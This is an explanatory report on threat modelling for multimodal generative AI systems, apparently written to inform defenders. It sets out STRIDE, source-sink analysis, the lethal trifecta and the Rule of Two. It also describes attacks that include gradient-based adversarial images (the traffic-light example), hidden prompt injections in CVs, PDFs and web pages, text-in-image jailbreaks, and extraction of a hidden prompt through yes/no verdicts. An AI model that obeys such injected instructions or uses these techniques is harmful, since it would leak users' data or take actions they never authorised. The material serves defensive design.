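# Security threat modelling for generative AI systems with text, image, audio and video inputs and outputs

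## What a threat model is and how generative AI systems are put together

A threat model is a structured account of what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how, and how its builders plan to respond. Engineers write them for banking sites, hospital databases and online shops. Generative AI systems, which produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, are harder to model. The same assistant may take in a typed question, a photographed letter and a voice message, search a company's files for an answer, and then send an email.

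Generative AI systems differ in modality, the kind of data a model takes in or produces (text, image, audio or video). They also differ in integration pattern, which is how the model connects to other things. It is an open question how far a threat model must change with each, and where one checklist will do for all of them.

### Four questions and a drawing

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) reduces threat modelling to four questions and defends the wording of each. The first is "What are we working on?" He prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen everything it has already finished, and finished software is expensive to change. The second, "What can go wrong?", avoids the word "threat" because specialists argue about its meaning. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" A team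 may remove a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or accept it. It may also stop collecting data it never needed. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", covers both the repairs and the analysis, including whether the analysis was effective and worth the time.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, applies these questions to generative systems in *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*. It advises builders to write their assumptions next to the drawing, such as how a model that needs records from another system will authenticate itself there. It also recommends revisiting the threat model when a new feature significantly changes the data flows. Adding photo upload to a text-only chatbot would be such a change.

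Many teams answer the first question with a data flow diagram, a drawing of a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues give the usual symbols in *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article. For an online shop, the server is a circle, the order database is a pair of parallel lines, the customer is a rectangle, and arrows show the requests and pages. A dotted line between customer and server marks a trust boundary, where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Hernan and colleagues advise drawing everything beyond that line simply as an outside party, since an attacker can send requests to the server without using the shop's web page. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, designers may need to validate or block whatever crosses such a line.

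These drawings grow quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a small firm's system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. The drawing has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, and only 3 of the processes use a language model.

For the second question, Microsoft's engineers developed STRIDE, a list of six threat categories whose initials form the name. Each category is the failure of one security property, and Hernan and colleagues also match each category to the diagram elements it can affect. The examples below come from an imaginary online shop.

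| Category | Property that fails | Elements affected | Example in an online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Processes, outside parties | A thief signs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Processes, flows, stores | A buyer alters the price in the request that the browser sends |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Processes, outside parties | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop has no log to prove it |
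| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Processes, flows, stores | A visitor changes the order number in the address bar and reads a stranger's invoice |
| Denial of service | Availability | Processes, flows, stores | A flood of requests takes the checkout offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Processes | An ordinary account reaches the staff page and issues refunds |

The procedure is to go through the diagram element by element and ask which categories apply. It helps beginners most, and Microsoft cautions that it can miss design flaws that emerge only when someone thinks like an attacker. Hernan and colleagues concede the more serious problem that nobody can show that individually safe components stay safe when combined, and threats often appear only in the combination. But Shostack, one of those colleagues, warns that the wider the view of the system, the smaller the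 share of findings the team can act on. Generative AI worsens this tension, because the group that connects a model to a mailbox has often built neither.

### The parts of a generative system

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) defines a generative AI system as software that places generative models inside a larger application, with prompts, data flows, memory, external tools and a user interface. The model is therefore one of several components on the system diagram.

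Before the model runs, ordinary software combines the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the user's new message and anything the system has looked up into a single prompt. The model computes an output from that prompt and keeps nothing. AWS's *Securing generative AI* explains that a released model is static, so storing new data or drawing on outside sources requires software around it. If an assistant brings up a detail from last week's conversation, that detail came from a memory outside the model, which belongs on the drawing as a data store with its own readers and writers.

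A retrieval store holds documents that the system searches at each request so that it can add matching passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Tools are functions that the model can request and other software carries out, such as a web search, a refund or an outgoing e-mail. Filters inspect inputs or outputs and are sometimes models themselves. The renderer displays the output. It may fetch a linked image or page while doing so, and this can send data out of the system, which a designer might not expect.

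Two features of this arrangement have no close match in the online shop. First, a database can withhold single rows or columns from a given user, but AWS notes that a model has no such control, so anyone allowed to query it can draw on everything it learned in training. The application therefore has to check a customer's rights before it puts a retrieved passage into the prompt. Second, the trust boundary (the dotted line) between the developer's instructions and a stranger's document is easy to draw while they are stored separately, but prompt assembly then merges them into one input.

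### One photo and one spoken request

Suppose a customer photographs a faulty kettle and its label, and types a question about the guarantee. On the conversion path, character-recognition software extracts the text from the photo, and prompt assembly places it beside the question. The language model receives only this text from the photo, not the scorched base or the size and colour of the print. A text filter after the recognition step inspects exactly what the model will receive.

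On the native path, an encoder turns the picture into numbers that the model processes together with the words. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model of this type, in which one neural network handles text, images and sound. The scorched base can now affect the answer, and so can anything else in the picture. But this path produces no written version of the picture, so a text filter can check only the typed question unless the designers add an image check or run character recognition separately.

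Now the customer says aloud, "Cancel my last order." ChatGPT's voice feature has handled such requests in both ways, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The original version chained a model that transcribed the speech, a language model that wrote a reply, and a third model that read the reply aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, processed and generated sound within a single model. GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, point out that the chained design was slow and ignored tone and pacing.

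The chain has advantages for a defender. In its developer guide *Voice agents*, OpenAI still recommends it where each stage needs to be visible, because an application can run policy checks on the transcript and produce speech only once it has an approved answer. A live voice model cannot wait for an approved answer before it speaks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the checks on GPT-Live run during the conversation, and the system can steer or interrupt a reply or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. The user may already have heard part of the reply by then.

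The native path still uses transcripts. Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* reported that OpenAI ran its moderation classifier for GPT-4o over text transcripts of the incoming and outgoing audio. Uberti and Malkani write that parts of GPT‑Live's safety infrastructure still work on separate messages, which a server derives from partial transcripts and timing signals. The model and the safety check then work from different versions of the same utterance, and OpenAI tells developers that a separate transcription model commonly introduces errors and inconsistencies. On the diagram, the native path has two arrows leaving the microphone, while the conversion path has one.

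| Component | Photo, conversion path | Photo, native path | Speech, conversion path | Speech, native path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Recognition: pixels in, letters out | Encoder: pixels in, numbers out | Recognition: sound in, words out | Encoder: sound in, numbers out |
| Text filter receives | Typed question and recognised letters | Typed question only, unless designers add a step | Transcript | A transcript made alongside, if there is one |
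| Model receives | Typed question and recognised letters | Typed question and encoded picture | Transcript | Encoded sound, with tone and pacing |

A single product may contain both paths. GPT‑Live passes harder tasks to another model, and a developer can keep an existing text workflow behind a voice interface. Labelling each flow on the diagram is therefore safer than labelling the whole product. Video usually reaches a model as still frames and a soundtrack, which may take different paths.

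### Four integration patterns

In the *standalone* pattern, a person talks to a model that has no connection to other data or to tools, such as when someone uses ChatGPT's public web page to collect ideas for a slogan. A *retrieval-connected* system adds passages from a data store to the model's input, as a shop's support chatbot does when it answers from the manuals. A model *embedded in a product suite* works inside software that people already use for mail, documents or calendars, as with the drafting and summarising features in Gmail and Word. An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. One example is ChatGPT's desktop application, whose voice feature can control the user's computer, as Uberti and Malkani report.

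The boundaries between these categories are blurry, especially around agents. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* describes one task, arranging a meeting, at four levels of agency. At the lowest level, the system searches calendars and reports free times but can't change anything, which makes it retrieval-connected in the terms used here. At the second, it prepares invitations that a person must approve. At the third, a person still starts the task, but the system sends the invitations without asking for approval. At the highest, the system monitors meeting notes and sends invitations when it finds that the participants agreed to meet again, so a sentence in a document triggers the action instead of a user request.

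Liao and colleagues also list four ways people encounter a generative system: direct use of a pre-trained model, use of a fine-tuned model (one trained further on specialised data), an application, and an agent with tools. The list follows a model's life cycle, so it mixes how the model is connected with who trained it. Keeping these separate makes it easier to place attacks on a diagram, because a model may be used alone or within an agent whether or not it has been fine-tuned.

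### Who controls the model

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses by how much of the model and its data an organisation owns. Scopes 1 and 2 cover bought services. Scope 1 is a consumer application, such as a public chat page, and scope 2 is an enterprise application with generative features, such as a scheduling program that drafts agendas. In scope 3 the organisation builds its own application on a model that another company supplies through a programming interface. In scope 4 it fine-tunes such a model on its own data, and in scope 5 it trains its own model from scratch.

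The scope determines which parts of the diagram a defender can change. AWS says that in scopes 1 and 2 the customer controls only its own data and the provider controls the rest. It therefore tells customers in those scopes to assess the provider's risks, and reserves threat modelling for scopes 3 to 5. That division seems too strict, because the buyer of an office suite can often decide which mailboxes and folders the assistant may read, even though it cannot alter the model. Those connections are also arrows on the diagram.

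A fine-tuned or newly trained model is as sensitive as the most sensitive data used to train it, and the only fully effective way to remove a record is to delete it from the training set and train again. AWS therefore suggests leaving personal data out of the model and supplying it through retrieval, where the application can still check who is asking. AWS, which sells services for building in scopes 3 to 5, presents the matrix as "a mental model". It helps sort systems into scopes but gives no evidence on how often attacks succeed in each one.

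### Names for the basic attacks

*Prompt injection* is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content that someone asked the model to process. AWS gives the example of a web page whose text directs an assistant to delete the user's e-mails. AWS also calls prompt injection an evolution of older attacks such as SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form field. Both attacks exploit the mixing of instructions with data, but the defence against SQL injection is harder to apply to a language model. A programmer can send a database its command and its data separately, whereas a language model receives both in one prompt.

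A *jailbreak* is input that a user gives a model to make it produce output its developer meant it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection.

In a *white-box attack* the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a change to the input will shift the output. In a *black-box attack* the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. A defender cannot tell from a system's AWS scope which of these to expect. In slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, AWS (2024) lists both Claude and Llama 2 under scope 3. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private, but Meta published Llama 2's, so anyone can download them and prepare an attack on their own computer.

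### A grid of inputs, outputs and connections

Four input modalities, four output modalities and four integration patterns make 64 combinations, not counting systems that mix input modalities. The grid below gives one everyday use for each pairing of input and pattern, with the output in brackets. It also marks actions, though they are not a modality, because an agent's output can take effect without anyone reading it.

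| Input | Standalone | Retrieval-connected | Embedded in a product suite | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A picture generator draws a poster from a description (image) | A support chatbot answers from the shop's manuals (text) | A slide program turns an outline into a short clip (video) | A scheduler reads meeting notes and sends invitations (text, action) |
| Image | A chat page names the plant in a photo (text) | A support chatbot matches a photo of a broken part to a manual page (text) | A photo editor removes a passer-by (image) | An assistant works from screenshots and clicks through a form (action) |
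| Audio | A voice assistant answers a spoken question (audio) | A telephone line answers from the current price list (audio) | A meeting program turns a call into minutes (text) | A voice assistant operates a desktop computer (audio, action) |
| Video | A chat page describes an uploaded clip (text) | A repair helper follows a camera feed and reads out steps from a manual (audio) | An editing program restyles a clip (video) | An assistant follows a shared screen and fills in orders (text, action) |

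## Theory: what an attacker gains from each kind of input and each connection

A security team can't develop a separate theory for each of the 64 combinations of input, output and connection, but most of the differences between them lie in how an attacker can influence the model and what the model's output can trigger in the surrounding system. The kind of input mainly affects how an attacker can influence the model, and the kind of connection mainly affects the consequences.

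### Steering a model with small changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an input that alters a model's output but that people barely notice, if at all. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* traces the idea to 2014, when researchers made invisible changes to a set of correctly classified pictures and the classifier then labelled all of them as ostriches.

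The attacker's task is an optimisation problem. Let x be the original picture, q the text that accompanies it and y the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change d that will

maximise P(y | x + d, q), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i.

P is the probability that the model produces y, dᵢ is the change to the i-th value in the picture, and e is the most that any single value may change. A small e keeps the altered picture close to the original.

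An attacker with the model's parameters can solve this with gradients. The gradient gives, for each value in the picture, the rate at which the model's score for y rises as that value rises. For a small change,

change in score ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ.

The best move within the limit is to shift every value by e, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The gain is e times the sum of the gradients' sizes. With three values, gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a limit of 0.1, the gain is 0.35. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 1024 × 1024 × 3 = 3,145,728 values, because each pixel stores one value each for red, green and blue. With so many values, changes far too small to notice can add up to a large shift in the score. The approximation holds only close to the starting point, so attackers take many short steps, recalculating the gradient each time and pulling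 back any value that has gone past the limit.

NVIDIA demonstrates the method on PaliGemma 2, an open model that takes images and text. The image shows a red traffic light and the question is always "should I stop or go?", so the attacker controls only the pixels. The model scores each candidate word before choosing one, and the exponential of the difference between two scores is the ratio of the words' probabilities. Early in the run, "stop" scored 13.13 and "go" 11.81, which made "stop" almost four times as probable. By the end, "stop" scored 5.56 and "go" 13.69, which made "go" exp(8.13), or about 3,400, times as probable.

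A generative model can output any token in its vocabulary, even if the designers of such a system plan for only two answers. When NVIDIA ran the same procedure with "eject" as the target, the model answered "eject". Software that acts on the model's answer therefore has to handle unexpected answers.

### Why gradients work on sound but not directly on words

Sound is like a picture in this respect. One second of audio at 16 kHz contains 16,000 samples, each measuring the height of the sound wave at one instant. A ten-second voice message has 160,000, about a twentieth as many values as the picture. Pixels and samples are technically discrete too, because a file usually stores each colour value as one of 256 levels and each sample as one of 65,536. But neighbouring levels look or sound almost identical, so an attacker can treat the values as continuous and round them at the end.

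Text has no such scale, because a language model receives it as tokens (words or pieces of words), each chosen from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens are numbered arbitrarily, so token 5,001 isn't a slightly stronger version of token 5,000. The model converts each token into a row of numbers, and an attacker can calculate a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient usually leads to values that don't match any token, so the attacker can't type the result. The attacker can use the gradient only as a hint about which token to swap, and then has to test the swap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes optimised jailbreaks as a search through possible prompts.

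Pictures and sound are easier to optimise than text because a small step produces a small and fairly predictable change in the score. Text isn't harder for lack of possibilities, since a 20-token phrase can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The picture has vastly more (if each value may only rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, the number of versions has about 1.5 million digits), but an attacker doesn't try every possibility for either.

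Text is no safer as an input for being hard to optimise, because attackers can write something convincing instead. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts by a software developer who helped to coin the term, discusses tests of 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Gradient methods were the least effective of the automated attacks, while human competitors got past every defence.

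### The person's copy and the model's copy

A customer looks at a photo at full size, but the model may never receive that file. If c stands for whatever the system does to the file on the way, the attacker's actual problem is to

maximise P(y | c(x + d), q).

The version of PaliGemma 2 in NVIDIA's demonstration processes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Resizing an uploaded 1024 by 1024 photo to that size leaves about 5% as many values as in the user's original.

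The resizing method matters as much as the amount of reduction. Suppose the program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the model's entire copy, while a person looking at the full-size picture mostly sees the other 15 pixels in each block. Averaging all 16 pixels makes this attack much harder, because each pixel in the small copy then depends on the whole block.

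Video widens the gap between what viewers see and what the model receives. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, and a system that samples one frame a second passes 60 of them to the model. A written message on a single sampled frame is on screen for a thirtieth of a second, too short for most viewers to read, but it fills one of the 60 frames the model receives. An uploader can also place forbidden material between the sampled frames, where viewers will see it but a safety check that works from the samples won't find it.

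| Conversion step | The person gets | The model gets | What an attacker can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing a picture | The full-size picture | A smaller copy of selected or averaged pixels | Detail that appears only in the smaller copy |
| Sampling video frames | A continuous clip | A few still pictures | A message on one sampled frame, or material between samples |
| Recognising speech | Voices, tone and background noise | A transcript | Sound that people take for noise and the recogniser turns into words |
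| Extracting text from a document | A formatted page | Characters without their colour or size | White text on a white page |

The attacks in the last row require no mathematics. The examples that Willison (2026) collects include a PDF with white text on a white background and a web page with instructions in type one pixel high. Another attacker showed a malicious page only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude's, and showed people a different page.

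Designers should therefore draw the conversion step as a separate process on the data flow diagram, with the uploaded file going in and the model's copy coming out. They can then run each check on the version it needs, such as a virus scan on the original file and a search for hidden instructions on the model's copy. A live voice system with a transcript-based filter needs two conversion processes, one for the model and one for the filter.

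The conversion path doesn't remove perturbations either. Character and speech recognisers usually contain neural networks, so an attacker may be able to alter a picture or recording until the recogniser returns different words. The language model receives only those words, which rules out many subtle effects but still allows prompt injection.

### From a large input space to a practical attack

The gain in the formula depends on the size of the gradients as well as their number, so an input with three million adjustable values doesn't necessarily give an attacker much influence. A higher-resolution photo of the same traffic light spreads the same content over more pixels, so each pixel tends to matter less and the total gain may barely grow.

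NVIDIA also assumed that the attacker had the complete model and knew the exact question in advance. Without the parameters, an attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's responses. The simplest method is to change one value at a time, but a single step on the full-size picture then takes more than three million queries, so a large input makes this method harder to use. A service that returns only finished text also may not reveal the scores needed to measure each change. Better methods sample many values at once, and an attacker can also prepare a picture on an open model in the hope that it works on a closed one. These methods need fewer queries but are less certain to work, and a threat model should record which of them the attacker would need.

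Attackers seldom control a whole picture, but they may be able to control part of it by attaching a sticker to an object in a camera's view or buying a banner advertisement that appears in an agent's screenshots. NVIDIA optimised an adversarial image patch and found that it was sensitive to placement, lighting, shadows and camera noise, and would probably fail as a real sticker. An attacker can make a patch more reliable by maximising the average of P over many simulated positions and lighting conditions, though a single patch that works in all of them is harder to find. An advertisement in a screenshot has no shadows or camera noise, so NVIDIA's doubts about stickers apply less strongly to computer-using agents.

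An attacker who can put legible words in a picture may not need invisible noise. Zhang and colleagues describe a jailbreak that puts the forbidden request in an image as text, so a filter for typed messages never receives it. For many products, readable text in images deserves attention before invisible noise, because an attacker can use it without the model's parameters or any computation.

### One stream for instructions and data

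Text in a photo can redirect a model because the model has no enforced boundary between the developer's instructions and the material it processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with a database, which can receive a command and its data separately through a parameterised query. The database then never runs a visitor's entry as a command, whatever the entry contains.

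A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that calculation gives any of them the status of commands. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that tells a model to score a CV and then adds the CV's text. If the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application, the model processes that sentence in the same calculation as the recruiter's instruction. AWS treats prompt injection as a descendant of SQL injection, but David C considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a fix as complete as parameterised queries are for SQL injection.

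Adding pictures or sound doesn't restore the boundary. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that images and audio can alter a multimodal model's behaviour just as text can. Labelling an upload "image only" limits the file format, but the image can still carry instructions.

Developers can make injections less likely to work by training the model to give priority to its instructions, by marking outside content as data, or by trying to detect attacks. David C objects that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He infers from how current models work that complete protection may never come, but this isn't a proof, and some system designs enforce the separation outside the model.

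Recent results show that the likelihood of a successful injection can be low. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent in a mode where software, not the user, approves actions. That is impressive, but even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% (at 95% confidence). The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they weren't independent, and a real attacker would keep adjusting. Attackers can also repeat an attack, and one that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he treats the problem as solved.

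David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Designers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they should assume that some attempts will succeed and limit the damage. On this view, an attacker who injects instructions into an agent could, at worst, do whatever direct access to its tools would allow. David C also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose material it is processing. An assistant reading an e-mail from a stranger would then have no more access than the stranger has.

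### From source to sink

The attacker's target y in the optimisation formula can be an action as well as text. Zhang and colleagues extend AI-generated content to include actions that an agent carries out through tool calls, requests to other services and system commands. If downstream software executes whatever the model requests, making a request more probable also makes the action more probable. Answering "Go" to a picture of a red light is a minor mistake on a chat page, but it is dangerous if a vehicle's controls depend on the answer.

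OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies source-sink analysis, a technique from conventional software security, to prompt injection. A source is where untrusted data enters and can influence the system, and a sink is where the model's output has an effect, such as sending a message, following a link or using a tool. The attacker needs both, plus a path between them. Slides from UT Austin place a trust boundary in the middle of that path, where trusted instructions and untrusted data meet in one context. They also note that a stale file can misdirect an agent without any attacker.

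The analyst marks every source and sink on a diagram, then traces the arrows between them. Suppose a shop's assistant accepts customers' photos and voice messages and suppliers' web pages, and can issue refunds, send e-mails and display linked images. Three sources and three sinks give up to nine paths. Accepting video adds up to three more, one to each sink, and giving the assistant access to the stock database adds up to one more from each source. Tool descriptions are a source that is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents receive them as ordinary text, so an outside supplier of a tool can write into the model's context, often without the user seeing the description.

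A false refund costs the shop the same whether the instruction arrived in a photo or a voice message, so a limit on refunds protects against both. A check on photos covers only one source and, as the resizing example showed, may inspect the wrong copy. OpenAI places one of ChatGPT's controls at the sink because recognising a well-written injection can be as hard as recognising a lie. This control, Safe Url, is designed to detect when a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party, and then asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

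A control at the final sink can come too late to prevent some of the harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies that a person must approve. Approval can stop a bad reply from going out, but the agent has already read the sensitive record, and the information may escape by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data the agent can access and its outgoing effects.

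### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short rules are quicker to apply than tracing every path. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker could then plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker. Willison counts images as untrusted content. He also counts loading an image or presenting a link for the user to click as external communication, because the agent can put stolen data in the address.

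A connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, fails the test because it could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. OpenAI released ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode in 2026 as an attempt to pass the test. The agent may still process hostile pages and private data, but the mode limits the outgoing network requests that could carry the data to an attacker. Willison approves of this restriction because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

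The trifecta covers only the theft of data. For example, an accounting agent might read scanned invoices and be able to change suppliers' bank details, but not send anything outside the company. It would pass Willison's test, but a forged invoice could still redirect a payment.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the last condition. Within a session, an agent may have no more than two of three properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

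- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The accounting agent has all three and fails. Meta's example of an e-mail assistant also fails, because it reads messages from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies unsupervised. An attacker could send it a spam message with instructions to forward private mail. Meta's web research assistant has only A and C, so it passes. It reads arbitrary sites and fills in forms, but it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins and has access to little private information.

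Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile content and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what counts as "sensitive". A team can't apply the rule until it has listed what it needs to protect, and it may overlook systems that belong to other people, such as the websites whose forms the research assistant fills in.

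Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, and under some conditions lets an agent read the web first and then switch to private data with communication turned off. But if the agent saves a note from a hostile page in its memory and reloads it the next day, the new session begins with untrusted content. The diagram should therefore show the memory store as a source of untrusted content, even when the agent wrote the note itself.

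Supervision is the weakest part of the rule in practice. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it. Willison cites a study of 1,053 paid developers in which only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic published the study in support of its automated alternative. An analyst should therefore not treat an approval button as equal to removing property C.

### Harm done by content alone

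Both rules concern what an injected agent can reach, so they do little to prevent harm caused by the content itself. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the lesser outcomes that its rule doesn't prevent. OpenAI warns that under Lockdown Mode an injection in a web page or uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer. For example, a hostile passage could lead an assistant to report that a recalled heater is safe, and a customer could then plug it in, even though no private data left the system and no tool ran.

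Source-sink analysis can cover this example if the analyst counts the reader as a sink. The analyst then asks what a person might do after reading, hearing or watching the output, and whether they have another way to check it. Microsoft recommends treating user safety and trust as assets alongside data, and includes persuasive but wrong answers among the harms to model. It also includes harms that involve no attacker, such as a user accepting an incomplete answer because the product makes errors hard to notice.

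In other cases the user is the attacker and a third person is the victim. A voice generator with no stored data, tools or web access passes both rules, but someone can still use it to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about fabricated intimate images, where the picture is itself the harm and people can keep producing new versions after a website removes the old ones. Disconnecting such a generator from mail and payments would change very little, because the user can save the file and send it by other means. Its threat model has to start from the output modality and the people the output could deceive or depict.

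## Threat-modelling methods for generative AI and trials with practitioners

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two miss harms such as voice fraud, so a team needs a fuller method of finding threats. Several now exist for AI systems, and they differ mostly in what the analyst lists first, which may be the system's valuable parts, known attacks, software layers or the people whose data the system handles. This starting point strongly affects which threats the analyst finds.

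### Starting from assets

An analyst using STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani published in 2021, first identifies the assets at each stage of a model's life, from data collection through training to deployment. The analyst then works out how each kind of asset could fail and which security property the failure would violate. For example, if a supplier slips mislabelled photos into a training set, the data loses its integrity, so the threat is tampering. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues class STRIDE-AI as a method for traditional machine learning, so an analyst applying it to a chatbot will probably have to add assets such as prompts.

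In ThreatFinderAI, which von der Assen and colleagues published in 2024, the analyst draws a data flow diagram with extra symbols for prompts and pre-trained models. A software tool then helps the analyst use scenarios from public catalogues of attacks to build attack graphs, which connect the steps an attacker might take. The results therefore depend on how complete and current those catalogues are.

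Microsoft's guidance of February 2026 also starts from assets, including the integrity of instructions and of an agent's actions. Microsoft recommends deciding early which actions the system must never take. It treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right, because many teams find that failures occur between components, where nobody has enforced the intended limits.

### Rare failures and large systems

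For very large systems, Microsoft prioritises failures by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response. Human reviewers may be able to handle rare, severe failures, but frequent ones need automatic controls. Microsoft argues against risk managers' common practice of ranking failures by impact multiplied by likelihood, because at this scale a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day.

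Suppose one failure costs £1 million and occurs once in 10 million requests, while another costs £20 and occurs once in 100. Multiplying cost by frequency gives an expected loss of 10p per request for the first and 20p for the second, so the £20 failure ranks higher. The £1 million failure would occur about ten times a day at a service with 100 million daily requests, but only about once in 27 years at a small firm with 1,000.

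But the number of requests multiplies both products equally, so scale alone doesn't show that the order is wrong. At the large service, the £20 failure would cost more in total. Microsoft's argument is more convincing against teams that dismiss a severe risk because it sounds unlikely. A better reason to distrust the product is that an attacker who discovers a rare failure can trigger it deliberately, which makes the measured frequency a poor guide to how often it will happen.

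Ranking by impact also has a weakness, because it can leave many threats tied. If an agent can make payments, many routes into it lead to the same worst outcome, and the team still needs some idea of how likely each one is to decide which to close first.

### Catalogues and layers

An attack catalogue gives the analyst threats to check against the diagram. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, groups attack techniques by tactic, the attacker's goal at that stage. The tactics run from reconnaissance to exfiltration (getting data out). Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, counted 14 tactics and 58 techniques, six of them specific to language models. An analyst can combine techniques into a plausible attack chain and look for where the system would let it through. Prompt injection appears under four tactics, including initial access and privilege escalation, because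 the same kind of input can get an attacker into a system or give them more rights once inside.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST AI 100-2 (revised in 2025), separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI and classifies them by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge. It is more useful for describing an attacker precisely than for working through a particular system diagram.

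MAESTRO, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, is a method for agents. The analyst divides the system into layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents the system interacts with, and looks for threats within and across layers. *Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026) divides generative systems in general in a similar way, with layers for training, model behaviour, retrieval, orchestration (the software that coordinates the model's steps) and interaction with users. It concludes that many of the risks are structural, so changing the settings won't remove them. Layers help with analysing attacks that spread from one part of a system to another. For example, a hostile tool description enters through orchestration, changes the model's output and may end up in a memory store that supplies later prompts.

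### The model as a threat actor

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, treats the model itself as a possible attacker because anyone who can influence its input may be able to direct its behaviour. This approach, which Brauchler calls Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA), doesn't assume that the model has bad intentions. The analyst gives the model no access that they would refuse an attacker. David C's "confusable deputy" leads to much the same precaution.

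The analyst draws a diagram of the protected data, the interfaces to it, the model and the users, and then considers four scenarios. An attacker might use the model to reach data that the user interface blocks, alter the answers that other users receive, poison the training data, or exploit the model's own assets, such as secrets in its prompt.

Hiding most of a model's output may not keep its hidden prompt secret. Brauchler describes an application in which a model judges visitors' jokes and the visitor sees only the verdict, "funny" or "unfunny". Through prompt injection, a visitor can make each verdict answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden prompt. Five reliable answers are enough to identify one letter of the alphabet.

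Brauchler considers filters inside or around the model too weak to be the main defence and changes the architecture instead. Suppose a shopping assistant can place orders and offers summaries of product reviews, and one review contains hostile instructions. In this design, a second model with no tools or confidential data writes the summary. The assistant leaves a placeholder in its reply, and ordinary code replaces it with the summary after the assistant has finished. The assistant never processes the review or the summary, so the review can't make it place an order, though the summary may still mislead the customer.

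Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, states that a language model exposed to untrusted data should be unable to read from or write to sensitive resources. This is stricter than Meta's Rule of Two, which can allow such a model to read private data.

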